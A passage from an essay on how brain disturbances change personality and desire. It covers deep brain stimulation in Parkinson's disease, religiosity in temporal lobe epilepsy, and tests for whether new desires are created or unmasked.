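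The disease itself could cause some of these changes. Vicentin, Chiriatti and Cona (2026), in *The structure of personality in Parkinson's disease*, note that earlier studies found lower extraversion and higher neuroticism in Parkinson's patients, though not consistently. The relatives of the DBS patients described very similar changes. *Personality dimensions of patients can change during the course of parkinson's disease* reached the conclusion in its title by studying patients who were still waiting for the operation. Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2020), in *He's Back so I'm Not Alone*, interviewed 11 patients and their caregivers before surgery and nine months after it. The review *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* reports that the changes described in these interviews were most pronounced when they accompanied worsening disease.

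Lower doses of dopamine medication may explain why some patients become withdrawn. Dopamine encourages exploration and novelty seeking, so Scharfenort's team suggests that reducing the medication could make people less outgoing. In the Oslo study, the average daily dose fell from the equivalent of 1,217 milligrams of levodopa to 636, and the number of patients taking a dopamine agonist fell from 37 to 18. A reduction that large might well make patients give up more easily.

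But lower doses can't explain every difference. Arten and Hamdan (2025), in *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, compared 23 DBS patients with 23 patients who took only medication and 23 healthy people. The DBS patients scored 23.0 on extraversion and the medication-only patients 27.6, although the DBS patients were taking slightly more dopamine medication on average. The DBS patients had also been ill for longer (17 years, compared with 8.7) and were more depressed, so the disease or their low mood could account for the difference. The researchers tested everyone only once, so nobody knows how outgoing the DBS patients were before surgery.

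Medication cuts are an even worse explanation for new impulsiveness. Dopamine agonists can make patients impulsive, so lower doses should make them more restrained. Pham and colleagues use this to argue that stimulation caused the impulsiveness that relatives reported in their study. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence that impulsiveness increased is weak.

Relief from symptoms can also be hard to adjust to. A patient who has organized his life around being ill suddenly has to meet ordinary expectations. Psychologists who studied people whose seizures had stopped after surgery called this the "burden of normality", and ethicists later applied the idea to DBS. Merner's team credits Agid and colleagues with being among the first to notice that patients could move much better after DBS and still be dissatisfied with other parts of their lives.

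If relief from stiffness and tremor caused the personality changes, the patients whose movement improved most should have changed most. Merner's team found no significant relationship between the two (correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.26). This counts against a simple version of the relief explanation, though with about 50 patients the study could reliably detect only correlations of roughly 0.34 or more. Relief may also depend less on how well someone moves than on what they can do again, such as driving or seeing friends without embarrassment.

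Families have to adjust as well. A spouse who has spent years managing pills and appointments may see a partner's new independence as selfishness, while the partner sees it as getting better. This could produce the kind of disagreement about agreeableness that Scharfenort's team found, even if both people described the same behavior accurately.

In obsessive-compulsive disorder, other parts of the treatment make it especially hard to tell which changes the stimulation caused. For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens about whether they had changed as people. These patients often still took medication, at lower doses, and their treatment included cognitive behavioral therapy. Any large drop in anxiety, however achieved, might have changed them in many of the same ways. Those who recovered enough to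 return to work could gain a social life and a daily routine from the job rather than directly from the electrode. Careful attention from a specialist team may also raise hopes and produce a placebo effect.

Personality questionnaires don't cleanly separate character from mood or illness. The neuroticism scale that Pham's team used covers moodiness, worry, guilt and lack of endurance. A depressed patient will score higher on it without any change in character, and so may someone exhausted by Parkinson's disease. Extraversion includes the ability to feel positive emotions, so the low extraversion scores of Arten and Hamdan's DBS patients may partly reflect their depression.

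### Changes that follow the settings

Adjustment is a poor explanation for changes that appear soon after doctors alter the stimulation and disappear when they reverse it. The clearest examples are cases of mania that doctors could start and stop by switching electrode contacts. The patients' illness, marriages and drug doses presumably hadn't changed much in between. Impulsive behavior also fits with laboratory findings that subthalamic stimulation makes people act hastily.

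Thomson and colleagues point out that personality changes can be brief and can fade after doctors reprogram the stimulator. Studies with fixed appointments will therefore miss some of the changes that depend most directly on stimulation, because a patient may be back to normal before completing a questionnaire. Questionnaires can also miss changes that are still present. Lewis and colleagues found that standard scales didn't adequately capture what their patients described in interviews. Skeptics could reply that the changes existed only in the patients' accounts, but a trait questionnaire has no question about Johnny Cash and might not have detected Mr. B.'s passion for his music.

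Averages can also hide a badly affected minority. *Caregiver burden and caregiver appraisal of psychiatric symptoms* describes a study that followed 64 Parkinson's patients and their caregivers through surgery. Caregivers had a heavier burden when the patient developed mood changes that depended on stimulation. Merner's four patients whose characteristics weakened would be easy to overlook in a group whose average rose, though nobody showed that stimulation caused their losses.

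Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, accept that ethicists should match their claims to the evidence, but their subtitle, "Deflating, but not Bursting, the Bubble", seems about right. With so few studies, we don't know how common direct effects are, but well-documented reversals are still evidence of them.

The lack of blinding weakens Mr. B.'s case, and it is also hard to avoid in Parkinson's disease. Patients can usually tell from their stiffness or tremor whether the stimulator is working, and their relief from illness comes and goes with it.

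Depression is better suited to a blinded test. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2023) describes patients who tried five settings over five months without knowing which they were receiving. One was inactive, two delivered 2 volts and two delivered 4. Interviewing patients and caregivers at the end of each period, before anyone revealed the settings, would help separate the effects of the current from those of surgery and hope.

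### Becoming someone else, or more oneself

Researchers can agree about how a patient now behaves and still disagree about whether he is a different person. De Haan and colleagues compare several philosophical accounts of personality change. Synofzik and Schlaepfer count even sensory and motor states as part of personality, so on their view any successful treatment for tremor changes it, and the useful question is how much. Witt and colleagues count only changes in core attitudes, on which many of a person's other attitudes depend. By that standard, Mr. B.'s new confidence might qualify, but his new taste in music probably wouldn't.

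The philosopher Marya Schechtman thinks identity depends on being able to understand one's life as a coherent story. A sudden change threatens identity by interrupting that story, and patients can recover by making the change part of it, for instance by remembering that they chose the operation. Françoise Baylis also doubts that DBS usually threatens identity, because people are always changing, including through illness and stigma. But she makes an exception for cases such as pathological gambling after DBS, when patients may no longer have a meaningful say in the direction of their lives.

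De Haan's team objects that Schechtman treats every change as something for the patient to adjust to, when sometimes the doctors should adjust the stimulator instead. A convincing story can also be false, since a family can explain a change just as coherently as a side effect or as "who he really is".

Patients' preferences don't settle whether a change reflects who they really are. A patient may dislike a change and still feel that it reveals his real self. Some Parkinson's patients with troublesome changes after DBS, and some of their spouses, have recognized the patient's real or younger self in the new behavior. Stimulation may have brought back something that the illness had suppressed, or the patients and spouses may have been explaining an unfamiliar mood in the most familiar terms they had. Liking the new state isn't good evidence either, since mania can feel wonderful. Couples were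 more likely to regard the changes as alien and beyond the patient's control when they saw them closely follow adjustments to the stimulator.

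## Does temporal lobe epilepsy make people religious?

By the 1830s, doctors were describing people with epilepsy as unusually devout. French physicians thought that patients turned to religion for consolation because they were disabled and isolated, according to *Sudden Religious Conversions in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* (Dewhurst and Beard, 1970). Modern writers look mainly to the temporal lobe for an explanation. They call the trait hyperreligiosity, a religious preoccupation unusually intense for the person and their community. If a disturbed brain can give people new aims by producing odd experiences that they then interpret, the effect should be clearest in people with temporal lobe epilepsy.

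Researchers disagree about whether temporal lobe epilepsy itself makes people religious. The American neurologist Norman Geschwind and his colleague David Bear thought that repeated seizures strengthen the links between perception and emotion, so that ordinary things begin to feel momentous. Others think that seizures, or the psychosis that sometimes follows them, cause intense experiences, which people explain with ideas they already have. Skeptics say there is little to explain, because the evidence for a link comes from unusual patients and poor comparisons.

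They are often talking about different things. A seizure may include a religious experience, a patient may develop religious delusions in the days after it, or someone may be devout all the time. The table takes its descriptions from Bazarra Castro, Martínez Macho and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Neural Pathways of Faith*, and its rates from Devinsky and Lai (2008), in *Spirituality and religion in epilepsy*. (In focal epilepsy, seizures start in one part of the brain.)

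| When | What happens | How long it lasts | How common it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| During a seizure | A sense of God's presence, visions, voices, ecstasy | Seconds to minutes | 0.4 to 3.1% of people with focal epilepsy |
| After a seizure | Belief in a divine mission, a need to preach | Hours to days | 1.3% of all patients, 2.2% of those with temporal lobe epilepsy |
| Between seizures | Lasting devotion, sometimes after a conversion | Years | Disputed |

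### How seizures could make everything feel important

Bear called the mechanism sensory-limbic hyperconnection. Information about sights and sounds passes through the temporal lobe to the amygdala and nearby structures, which attach emotional importance to a few of them. In temporal lobe epilepsy, the diseased tissue also fires in short bursts between seizures. Waxman and Geschwind (1975), in *The interictal behavior syndrome of temporal lobe epilepsy*, proposed this firing as the physical basis of the personality changes they described. On Bear's theory, the bursts strengthen the connections involved in whatever the person is seeing or thinking at the time, so over the years the person responds emotionally to more and more things.

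Someone living in such a world might well look for a cosmic purpose behind it and write at length because every detail seems to matter. Neurologists now call this combination Geschwind syndrome, which also includes reduced interest in sex, moral earnestness, and long-winded conversation that is hard to end.

The loss of sexual interest fits a contrast that the French neurologist Henri Gastaut drew with Klüver-Bucy syndrome, in which the things monkeys see seem to lose their emotional meaning. If cutting the connection between perception and emotion makes monkeys fearless and hypersexual, strengthening it should make people intense, anxious to get things right and hard to arouse. This argument makes the theory plausible, but researchers still have to show that the traits are more common in people with temporal lobe epilepsy than in comparable people without it.

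The theory also explains why patients would develop a general outlook instead of a craving for one thing. The stimulation that made Robinson and Berridge's rats pursue sugar or cocaine came at particular moments, but a patient's diseased tissue can fire at any time, so the extra significance should attach to almost everything.

Nothing in the theory is specifically about God. A person who finds everything momentous could just as easily become a poet or a political obsessive. *Epilepsy and the "dark" literature of the Greek novelist Demosthenes Voutyras* mentions that hyperreligiosity may appear as a deeply felt atheism. That makes sense if the change is in how much religious questions matter to the patient. But the theory is then harder to refute, because both believers and unbelievers could count as evidence for it.

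The neurologist Vilayanur Ramachandran tried a more direct test in a pilot study. Two people with temporal lobe epilepsy sweated more than usual, a sign of emotional arousal, when he showed them religious material. Aaen-Stockdale (2012), in *Neuroscience for the soul*, found no successful attempt to repeat or extend this experiment. Even if the result is right, a strong reaction to religious material in particular doesn't quite fit Bear's theory, which predicts that patients with hyperconnected brains should also react more strongly to ordinary things, such as a picture of a teapot.

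### Experiences during a seizure

Most people have nothing like a religious experience during their seizures. Greyson, Broshek and colleagues (2015), in *Mystical experiences associated with seizures*, interviewed 100 patients from an epilepsy clinic in Virginia, 98 of whom completed a standard questionnaire on mystical experience. These patients rated 16 statements from 1 to 5. The psychologist who devised the questionnaire had suggested counting an average of at least 4 as mystical. Nobody reached that average, and 85 patients scored 2 or less.

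Only 55 of the 98 patients could recall any experience connected with their seizures. They described fear, déjà vu, flashing lights, a smell of sulfur and "a sound like Rice Krispies". Twenty-seven patients scored at least 4 on the items about being unable to put the experience into words, but only one scored that high for peace or bliss, and one for sacredness.

The study could have missed some religious experiences. The neurologists who referred the patients left out anyone whose psychotic symptoms would make their answers unreliable. The scoring also averages many features, including a sense of unity and the loss of time and space, so a patient who was suddenly certain that God existed, but felt nothing else unusual, would score well below 4.

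Greyson and colleagues found no connection between the scores and the lobe or side of the brain where the seizures started. But Devinsky and Lai report that patients who have religious experiences during seizures more often have epilepsy of the right temporal lobe. Both could be true, because if the usual rates are right, Greyson's sample of 98 would include at most three such patients, probably too few to show a link.

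Aaen-Stockdale notes that between 20 and 60 percent of the general population report a religious experience, compared with about 1 to 2 percent of patients in the larger epilepsy studies. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the population surveys cover a whole lifetime while the patient figures cover experiences linked to seizures. They do show that most religious experiences have nothing to do with epilepsy, though some seizures might still cause them.

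A person's upbringing can shape the movements they make during a seizure. Many patients make automatic gestures, such as smacking their lips or rubbing their hands. In a Brazilian study, 4 of 530 patients made the sign of the cross, and all four had temporal lobe epilepsy. Garcia-Santibanez and Sarva (2015) note in *Isolated Hyperreligiosity in a Patient with Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* that Brazil has more Catholics than any other country. The seizure presumably set off a gesture these patients had practiced since childhood, whether or not they felt anything religious at the time.

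Expectation can produce unusual experiences without a seizure. The Canadian neuroscientist Michael Persinger claimed that weak magnetic fields over the temporal lobes could make healthy people sense an invisible presence. Another group borrowed his equipment and couldn't reproduce the effect, but found that suggestible volunteers reported more unusual experiences. Critics also argued that the fields were far too weak to affect neurons.

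### Religious psychosis after a seizure

The evidence is stronger for the hours and days after a seizure, when some patients develop postictal psychosis, a temporary state of delusions or hallucinations. López Rodrigo, Palomo Monge and colleagues (2023) report in *Postictal psychosis in a psychiatric pacient, about a case* that it affects 3 to 8 percent of people with epilepsy. By their criteria, it begins within a week of the seizure and lasts between 15 hours and three months. Their 82-year-old patient had religious delusions and visions within hours of a seizure.

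In *Religious experiences in epileptic patients with a focus on ictus-related episodes*, Ogata and Miyakawa (1998) examined 234 Japanese patients and found three who had religious experiences connected with their seizures. All three had temporal lobe epilepsy and had become psychotic after seizures, a condition called postictal psychosis. Among patients with that condition, the rate was 27.3 percent, which works out at 3 of 11.

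Later reviews have made these three people look like more evidence than they are. They made up 1.3 percent of all patients in the study and 2.2 percent of the 137 with temporal lobe epilepsy. Devinsky and Lai give exactly these rates for religious experiences after seizures, and Bazarra Castro and colleagues repeat them in 2026. Greyson and colleagues cite the same study for a rate of 0.4 percent, apparently because only one of the three had an experience during a seizure.

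None of the three Japanese patients followed only traditional Buddhism. Their beliefs variously included Shinto, a new Christian sect, modern Japanese religions and folk beliefs. According to Aaen-Stockdale, a mother or mother-in-law had strongly influenced each patient's religious development. He suspects that the patients were religious because of the people around them and so interpreted their psychotic or epileptic episodes in religious terms, which psychologists call attribution. Attribution explains the content of the experiences well, but not why they were so intense or why they came after seizures.

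### A revelation recorded on EEG

One patient had a revelation while doctors in Jerusalem were recording his brain's electrical activity with scalp electrodes (EEG). *God has sent me to you* (Arzy and Schurr, 2016) describes him as a 45-year-old factory worker, an Orthodox Jew who kept the usual rituals but had no deep religious feelings. He had scarring in his right temporal lobe, and his doctors had reduced his medication to observe his seizures.

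Eight hours after the last of these seizures, he froze in bed and stared at the ceiling for several minutes. He later said he had felt God approaching. He began to chant prayers quietly, put on his skullcap, and shouted that God was the Lord. He believed God had ordered him to bring redemption to the people of Israel. He pulled off the electrodes and went around the ward looking for followers. When doctors questioned him, he had no definite plan, but he was sure God would tell him what to do. They gave him the antipsychotic olanzapine, and the episode ended within several hours.

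Arzy and Schurr call this a religious conversion, though the patient had practiced the same religion all along. His belief that God had given him a mission was new.

The researchers compared 35 one-second stretches of EEG from the start of the episode with 35 recorded before it, shortly after he entered the hospital. One pattern of fast activity, at 30 to 40 cycles a second, lasted an average of 180 milliseconds per stretch during the episode and 3 milliseconds before it. They traced this activity to the left prefrontal cortex and found no such change in 12 healthy people recorded twice. They concluded that the revelation had more to do with the frontal lobe's control processes than with the temporal lobe.

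That is a lot to conclude from one man. Tense muscles in the face and scalp produce signals at similar frequencies, and he was eight hours past a seizure and on less medication than usual. The researchers would need recordings from the same stage after other seizures, when he had no revelation, to separate the religious episode from ordinary recovery. His episode also came slightly early for postictal psychosis, in which symptoms appear between 12 hours and seven days after the seizure, according to *Post-ictal Psychosis* (Ramalheira, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2025).

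### Does treating the seizures end the religiosity?

Temporal lobe epilepsy often seems to make people religious when they become psychotic after a seizure. Garcia-Santibanez and Sarva describe a 40-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department insisting, "God is with me and I do not need doctors or medications." He took every question as an attack on his faith and tried to convert the staff to Islam. His family said his religious thoughts had increased after a recent major seizure. He had also stopped taking his epilepsy drugs.

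An EEG showed abnormal activity over the right frontal and temporal lobes, but a brain scan was normal. He refused intravenous drugs as "antireligious poison", but the staff persuaded him to take his usual tablets. After three days his wife said he was back to normal. His recovery doesn't prove the tablets worked, because postictal psychosis can also end without them. But he had gone through similar episodes before when he missed his medication, and that repeated pattern is better evidence than one recovery.

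The woman in Ramalheira and colleagues' report was 40 and lived abroad with her partner and child. She suddenly flew to Lisbon because she falsely believed that her father was a Portuguese yoga master. She was agitated and had mystical delusions when police later brought her to a psychiatric emergency room. She recovered on an antipsychotic and a sedative. Her urine contained traces of cannabis, so epilepsy may not have been the only cause.

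Conversions sometimes outlast the episode that set them off. Dewhurst and Beard described six patients with temporal lobe epilepsy who converted suddenly. Their paper is now a standard reference, but it is poor evidence of how often such conversions happen. They called them uncommon and cited 17 other studies, some of them large, that reported none. Devinsky and Lai conclude that many of the conversions linked to epilepsy happened after a seizure. An intense psychotic episode could therefore explain them without the slow build-up of connections that Bear proposed.

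### Is there a lasting religious personality?

Geschwind and Bear's theory is mainly about patients' personalities between seizures, where the evidence is weakest. Part of the early support came from Slater and Beard's 1963 study of 69 people with epilepsy and a psychosis resembling schizophrenia. About 26 of them (38 percent) had religious or mystical experiences, and three-quarters of those 26 had temporal lobe epilepsy.

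Aaen-Stockdale noticed that three-quarters of the whole sample had temporal lobe epilepsy too, so patients with the temporal form were no more likely than the others to have had religious experiences. All 69 patients were psychotic, and the psychosis could have caused the experiences, since religious delusions are common in people who are psychotic for other reasons. He also notes that Slater and Beard had picked the patients out of their routine practice because they were unusual.

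Waxman and Geschwind's 1975 paper consisted of case reports. Two years later Bear and Paul Fedio tried to measure the personality with questionnaires, comparing patients who had temporal lobe epilepsy with healthy people and people with neuromuscular disorders. The epilepsy patients scored higher on religiosity than the other groups, according to Bazarra Castro and colleagues, particularly when the epilepsy involved the right side of the brain. But neither comparison group has seizures, takes epilepsy drugs for years or lives with the stigma of epilepsy, and any of these might affect how someone thinks about God and fate.

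A better comparison is with people who have other kinds of seizures. Tucker, Novelly and Walker compared these groups in *Hyperreligiosity in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* (1987) and found that the temporal lobe group was no more religious. This is some of the best evidence for the skeptics' view, because the comparison controls for much of what all people with seizures have in common.

People with epilepsy may even be less observant than the general population. In 2002 the researchers Thomas Hayton and Laura Boylan told a neurology meeting that patients were less likely to pray or to attend services regularly, according to Beliefnet's *Epileptics feel God but pray less often* (2002). Many people with epilepsy can't drive, which might keep them from services but wouldn't stop them from praying at home.

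Some studies suggest a link between temporal lobe epilepsy and religiosity. Garcia-Santibanez and Sarva cite one from 2014 in which people with temporal lobe epilepsy rated themselves as more spiritual, though so did patients with less education. They also cite a 1989 study in which 51 percent of 50 patients reported an experience of salvation. (One of these figures must be slightly wrong, since 51 percent of 50 is 25.5.) It is hard to say whether half is a lot without knowing how many other people from the same churches and towns would report such an experience.

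The findings may conflict partly because researchers measure different things. Devinsky and Lai distinguish ecstatic experience from everyday religious beliefs and habits, and suggest that the two depend on different parts of the brain. A patient could have unusually many uncanny feelings and still go to church less often than their neighbors.

*An investigation of religiosity and the Gastaut-Geschwind syndrome* (Trimble and Freeman, 2006) compared 28 religious patients with epilepsy, 22 patients with epilepsy who expressed no interest in religion, and 30 regular churchgoers. The religious patients were more likely than the other patients to have had postictal psychosis and to have abnormalities on both sides of the brain. They also had more of the other traits of Geschwind syndrome. This design can't show that epilepsy makes people religious, because the researchers chose the patients by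 their religiosity. But the results do suggest that episodes of psychosis could lead to lasting devotion. All three of Ogata and Miyakawa's patients were also hyperreligious between seizures.

In a brain-imaging study that Garcia-Santibanez and Sarva discuss, Wuerfel and colleagues measured the hippocampus and amygdala in 33 patients whose epilepsy had resisted treatment. Patients with high religiosity scores had a smaller right hippocampus, but their amygdalas were no different. Neither structure was related to writing or sexual interest. If Bear's theory were right, we would expect some difference in the amygdala and some common basis for the three traits. The study compared three traits with two structures on both sides of the brain, so its one positive result could also be due to chance. And because the patients were measured only once, the study can't show whether the smaller hippocampus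 came before the religiosity.

The theory still has defenders. Blumer (1999), in *Evidence supporting the temporal lobe epilepsy personality syndrome*, describes deeper emotion and a serious, ethical and spiritual manner, which he considers a positive change. He also says the changes are subtle in most patients. A questionnaire about prayer could easily miss a subtle trait, but an experienced doctor who expects to find it could also see it in patients who don't have it.

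Age and other diseases can also make it harder to tell whether epilepsy caused a conversion. Barr, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Religious conversion in an older male with longstanding epilepsy*, report on a 75-year-old who had converted 15 years earlier and whose thinking and behavior had steadily declined since. That decline suggests that a second brain disease, not his epilepsy, may have caused the conversion. Diagnoses of epilepsy in historical figures are even more doubtful. *Saint Paul, the Apostle, and the Gastaut-Geschwind syndrome* counts Paul's religious intensity as evidence that he had epilepsy, which is speculation.

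### The atheist who bought a rosary

The most useful recent case is a 53-year-old woman treated in Madrid by Bazarra Castro and colleagues. She was an atheist with no interest in spirituality and no history of psychiatric illness. For six months she had suffered from headaches and had five or six brief attacks of déjà vu a day. A scan showed a meningioma pressing on the inner side of her right temporal lobe, with marked swelling around it.

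Her doctors prescribed the epilepsy drug levetiracetam, and the seizures became less frequent. In the following weeks she began to have a different kind of episode once or twice a day. For several minutes she was absolutely certain that God existed, and felt safe, as though she had received a revelation. She prayed spontaneously, bought a rosary and took up daily religious practice.

Surgeons then removed the tumor except for the part attached to vital nerves and the carotid artery, and relieved the pressure on the temporal lobe. After the operation she had no more attacks of déjà vu or sudden certainty, but she kept her faith and still prayed every day. Her belief became calmer and more reasoned, without the overwhelming sense of God's presence.

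In the Madrid case, the new behavior continued after doctors removed its apparent cause. By contrast, the Virginia schoolteacher's behavior faded after his tumor was gone, and Mr. B. went back to the Rolling Stones whenever his stimulator failed.

The evidence that her episodes were seizures is indirect. They were short, repetitive and sudden, and a 24-hour EEG showed irritation in the right temporal lobe but didn't capture an attack. It is also unclear when the episodes stopped. In one passage the seizures resolve spontaneously as her beliefs change, while in another the episodes stop after surgery. If they had already stopped, the operation can't have been the cause. Bazarra Castro and colleagues also don't report how long they followed her, which matters because a change of faith is more remarkable if it lasts for years than if it fades within months.

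The religious episodes began only after she started levetiracetam, which can affect mood and behavior. But she took the same dose after surgery and had no further episodes, so the drug alone probably did not cause them.

Her doctors also examined the uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibers connecting the temporal lobe with the orbitofrontal cortex. Their scan traced 32 percent fewer fibers on the right side than on the left. They suggest that this disturbed how her brain assigned meaning to experience, but acknowledge that the finding doesn't prove causation. A tumor in that position would press on the bundle in any patient, and most such patients presumably don't become religious.

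In their review of the field, they conclude that no single theory explains religiosity in epilepsy, and they call for larger, more systematic studies. They searched for papers that dealt directly with religious phenomena in epilepsy. That is a sensible way to learn what the experiences are like, but it will mostly find patients who had them, so it can't answer the skeptics.

### What changed in these patients

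The Madrid woman's experiences best fit a change that began with how certain and important things felt to her. During an attack, God's existence seemed beyond doubt. She came to believe in God and therefore wanted to pray. After surgery the overwhelming feeling disappeared, but she still believed and prayed, so the feeling was probably necessary to start the change but not to sustain it.

The neurologists Jeffrey Saver and John Rabin propose that the limbic system tags experiences with emotional significance, and that a seizure can attach this tag to an otherwise neutral experience. The experience then feels more real than ordinary life. The person remembers it that way, and the memory can keep supporting a belief after the seizures have stopped.

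A single powerful experience can also leave a lasting impression on people with healthy brains. Aaen-Stockdale describes an experiment in which volunteers took psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. Fourteen months later, most of them still rated it among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives. They were already religious, though, so their ratings don't show that such an experience would convert an atheist.

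The interpretation view is right that people draw on their own culture. The factory worker in Jerusalem put on his skullcap, the man in the emergency room preached Islam, and the woman in Madrid bought a rosary. But her certainty seems to have been about God from the start, rather than a conclusion she drew from a strange sensation. At least in her case, the seizure may have directly produced belief in an idea that any Spaniard would know well, even without believing it.

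In psychosis after a seizure, the change in belief is easier to see. The factory worker wanted followers because he thought God had sent him, so we needn't assume the seizure also gave him a separate desire to lead people. If patients like him stop preaching as soon as they stop believing, they wanted to preach only because of the belief. The lasting change that Geschwind and Bear described, in how important things feel, would be deeper because it could alter almost everything a person cares about, but the better-controlled studies don't show that temporal lobe epilepsy usually causes it.

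It is harder to say whether the Madrid woman ended up with a new desire of her own. People often come to value for its own sake something they first did for a reason, and she may have come to value daily prayer this way. One way to find out would be to ask whether she would miss praying if she lost her faith.

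## Was the desire there before? How the rival views can be tested

The woman in Madrid, an atheist, probably hadn't been secretly devout, because she had little reason to hide any faith. Doctors can seldom be as confident that the desire is new in a man who approaches children sexually, or even in one who gambles. They usually meet him after the disturbance has begun, so they have to rely on what he and his family say about earlier years.

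The rival views still make different predictions. The table lists them, with separate rows for the two versions of the lost-brake view. "Dose" here means anything that varies in strength, such as the amount of a drug, the voltage of a stimulator or the size of a tumor.

| View | How specific is the new object? | Do fantasies and arousal change, or only acts? | Do unrelated impulses appear? | How does the effect follow dose? | What remains once the cause is gone? |
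|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created desire | Narrow, with no earlier history | Both change | Not necessarily | Grows with dose, or starts at some level | Little, apart from learned habits |
| Lost brake: hidden desire | As specific as the desire always was | Only acts | Usually | Acts begin once restraint is weaker than the desire | The desire, back under control |
| Lost brake: broken filter | Broad, taking in many unsuitable people | Both change | Often | More kinds of people become attractive | Little |
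| Stronger wanting in general | Depends on habits and surroundings | Both grow stronger | Several appetites grow | Grows steadily | Learned habits, which fade slowly |
| Interpreted experiences | Fits ideas the person already knows | Fantasies follow the new belief | Only those the belief calls for | Follows the experiences more than the dose | The belief and its aims may stay |
| Adjustment and reporting | Varies with circumstances | Neither, in a blinded test | Whatever recovery makes possible | Follows relief and expectations | The new way of life may stay |

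Case reports are a poor guide to how specific a new desire is, because doctors describe the behavior that brought the patient to them and may never ask about other desires. *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality* lists changes in sexual orientation and paraphilias (unusual sexual interests) among the reported effects of dopamine drugs. It also lists heightened libido and visits to prostitutes, so a new interest may often come with a stronger sex drive.

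Evidence about unrelated impulses is partly circular. Of the 13 specialists whom Scarpazza and colleagues surveyed, 12 agreed that acquired pedophilia can't be the only symptom of brain damage and should come with other changes in behavior or neurological signs. A doctor who follows this rule won't diagnose it in a man whose only symptom is a new attraction to children, yet such a man would be the best evidence that damage can create a desire.

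### Desire measured on and off medication

Researchers have measured desire as well as acts in Parkinson's patients who became hypersexual on dopamine drugs. *A circuit‐based approach to modulate hypersexuality in Parkinson's disease* (Mata‑Marín, Pineda‑Pardo and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 such men with 14 other male patients. The men pressed buttons while looking at pictures of dressed and undressed women, and sometimes had to stop a press they had already begun. They did this task once on their medication and once after about 12 hours without it, and rated their sexual desire before and after the task each time.

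Before the task, the hypersexual men's average desire rating was almost the same on medication (2.74) and off it (2.76). Afterwards it had risen to 5.65 on medication and 4.43 off it. The other patients' ratings stayed at about 1 or below. So the drugs seem to have strengthened the men's response to sexual pictures, which weaker inhibition alone wouldn't do. But the hypersexual men reported much more desire than the others even off medication. The drugs may not have worn off in 12 hours, months of treatment may have had a lasting effect, or these men may always have had stronger sexual desire. Nobody had measured their desire before treatment.

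Restraint matters too. In a second experiment, with 18 hypersexual patients, Mata‑Marín's team used magnetic pulses to excite a frontal area that helps to stop movements. Compared with a sham treatment, the pulses made the patients better at stopping their movements when they saw sexual pictures.

Brain scans also suggest that the drugs affect both desire and restraint. Politis, Loane and colleagues (2013), in *Neural response to visual sexual cues in dopamine treatment-linked hypersexuality*, scanned 12 hypersexual patients. The more their desire rose, the more active their ventral striatum became. When the patients were off medication, sexual pictures also made some brain areas less active than at rest. This drop disappeared on medication, so the researchers suggest that the drugs release an inhibition. However, a pilot study of 20 patients, *Inhibitory framing in hypersexual patients with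 Parkinson's disease*, found no relevant effect of medication on the brain's response to such pictures, and both studies were small.

Higher agonist doses raised the risk of an impulse control disorder in Corvol's French cohort but apparently not in people with pituitary tumors. Even if the risk rises smoothly with dose across a cohort, desire may not rise smoothly in each patient. If each patient began to gamble abruptly at a different dose, the share of gamblers would still climb steadily as doses increased.

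### What an on-off reversal shows

In an on-off reversal, a behavior appears with a brain disturbance, fades when doctors remove the disturbance, and returns when the disturbance does. This is good evidence that the disturbance causes the behavior, since other possible causes, such as a bad marriage or approaching old age, wouldn't come and go on the same schedule.

Acts that start and stop with a brain disturbance don't show whether the disturbance created the desire behind them. Suppose a man acts on a desire whenever it is stronger than his restraint, and that we could score both from 0 to 10. If a tumor creates the desire, the desire might rise from 0 to 8 while restraint stays at 6. If the tumor uncovers a hidden desire, the desire might stay at 5 while restraint falls from 6 to 2. If the tumor increases wanting in general, it might double an ordinary desire from 4 to 8 while restraint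 stays at 6. In all three cases the man acts while he has the tumor, stops after the operation and starts again if the tumor grows back. Repeating the cycle ten times would make it more certain that the tumor causes the acts, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

To tell a hidden desire from a created one, researchers have to measure it while the patient is well. After his operation, the man with a hidden desire still has a desire of 5 but is controlling it, while the man with a created desire is back to 0. For the Virginia schoolteacher, that would have meant testing whether he was still attracted to children between his two operations. A created desire would be harder to tell from a broken filter, because in both cases the attraction would disappear once the tumor was removed. The best clue would be whether many kinds of unsuitable people attracted him while he had the tumor,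 as they should if his filter was broken.

### When the change outlasts its cause

*Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a 64-year-old factory supervisor with Parkinson's disease and a history of depression. He felt his depression and anxiety lift as soon as his stimulators were turned on. For nine months he was cheerful, talkative and sometimes irritable, and he and his wife resisted any change to the settings.

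His doctors then switched on a second contact in the right electrode to treat remaining stiffness and tremor. Within about a week of his leaving the hospital, his family reported that he was preoccupied with gambling, which was new. Police later stopped him for dangerous driving. By then he was severely manic, believed his doctors were conspiring with the police, and threatened to kill his wife.

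When the doctors turned the stimulators off, his stiffness and slowness returned at once, but the mania continued. He spent six weeks in a psychiatric ward, taking lithium and an antipsychotic. The doctors then gradually restored the earlier settings, and his good mood came back without the mania.

The stimulation probably started an episode that could continue on its own, as episodes of bipolar disorder do. The case is not a full on-off reversal, though, because the doctors went back to the earlier settings and he was still taking lithium. Given his history of depression, he might have been about to have a first manic episode anyway, although the timing makes that less likely.

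Most patients recover faster. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (Lellis, Herbas and Silva, 2024) describes one man whose hypomania came under control 48 hours after doctors cut the stimulation from 130 pulses a second to 5, and another whose mania faded within three days of a switch to a higher contact on the electrode. *Long‐Term Efficacy and Resting‐State Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Changes* reports that one patient's hypomania during stimulation for bipolar disorder disappeared completely when the stimulation stopped.

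Impulse control disorders often last long after patients stop taking dopamine agonists, even though the drug leaves the body within days or weeks. The American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson’s Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018) reports that 30 people in Corvol's cohort stopped the drug while they had such a disorder, and half of them were free of it a year later. Something other than the drug's presence in the body must have sustained the behavior in the rest.

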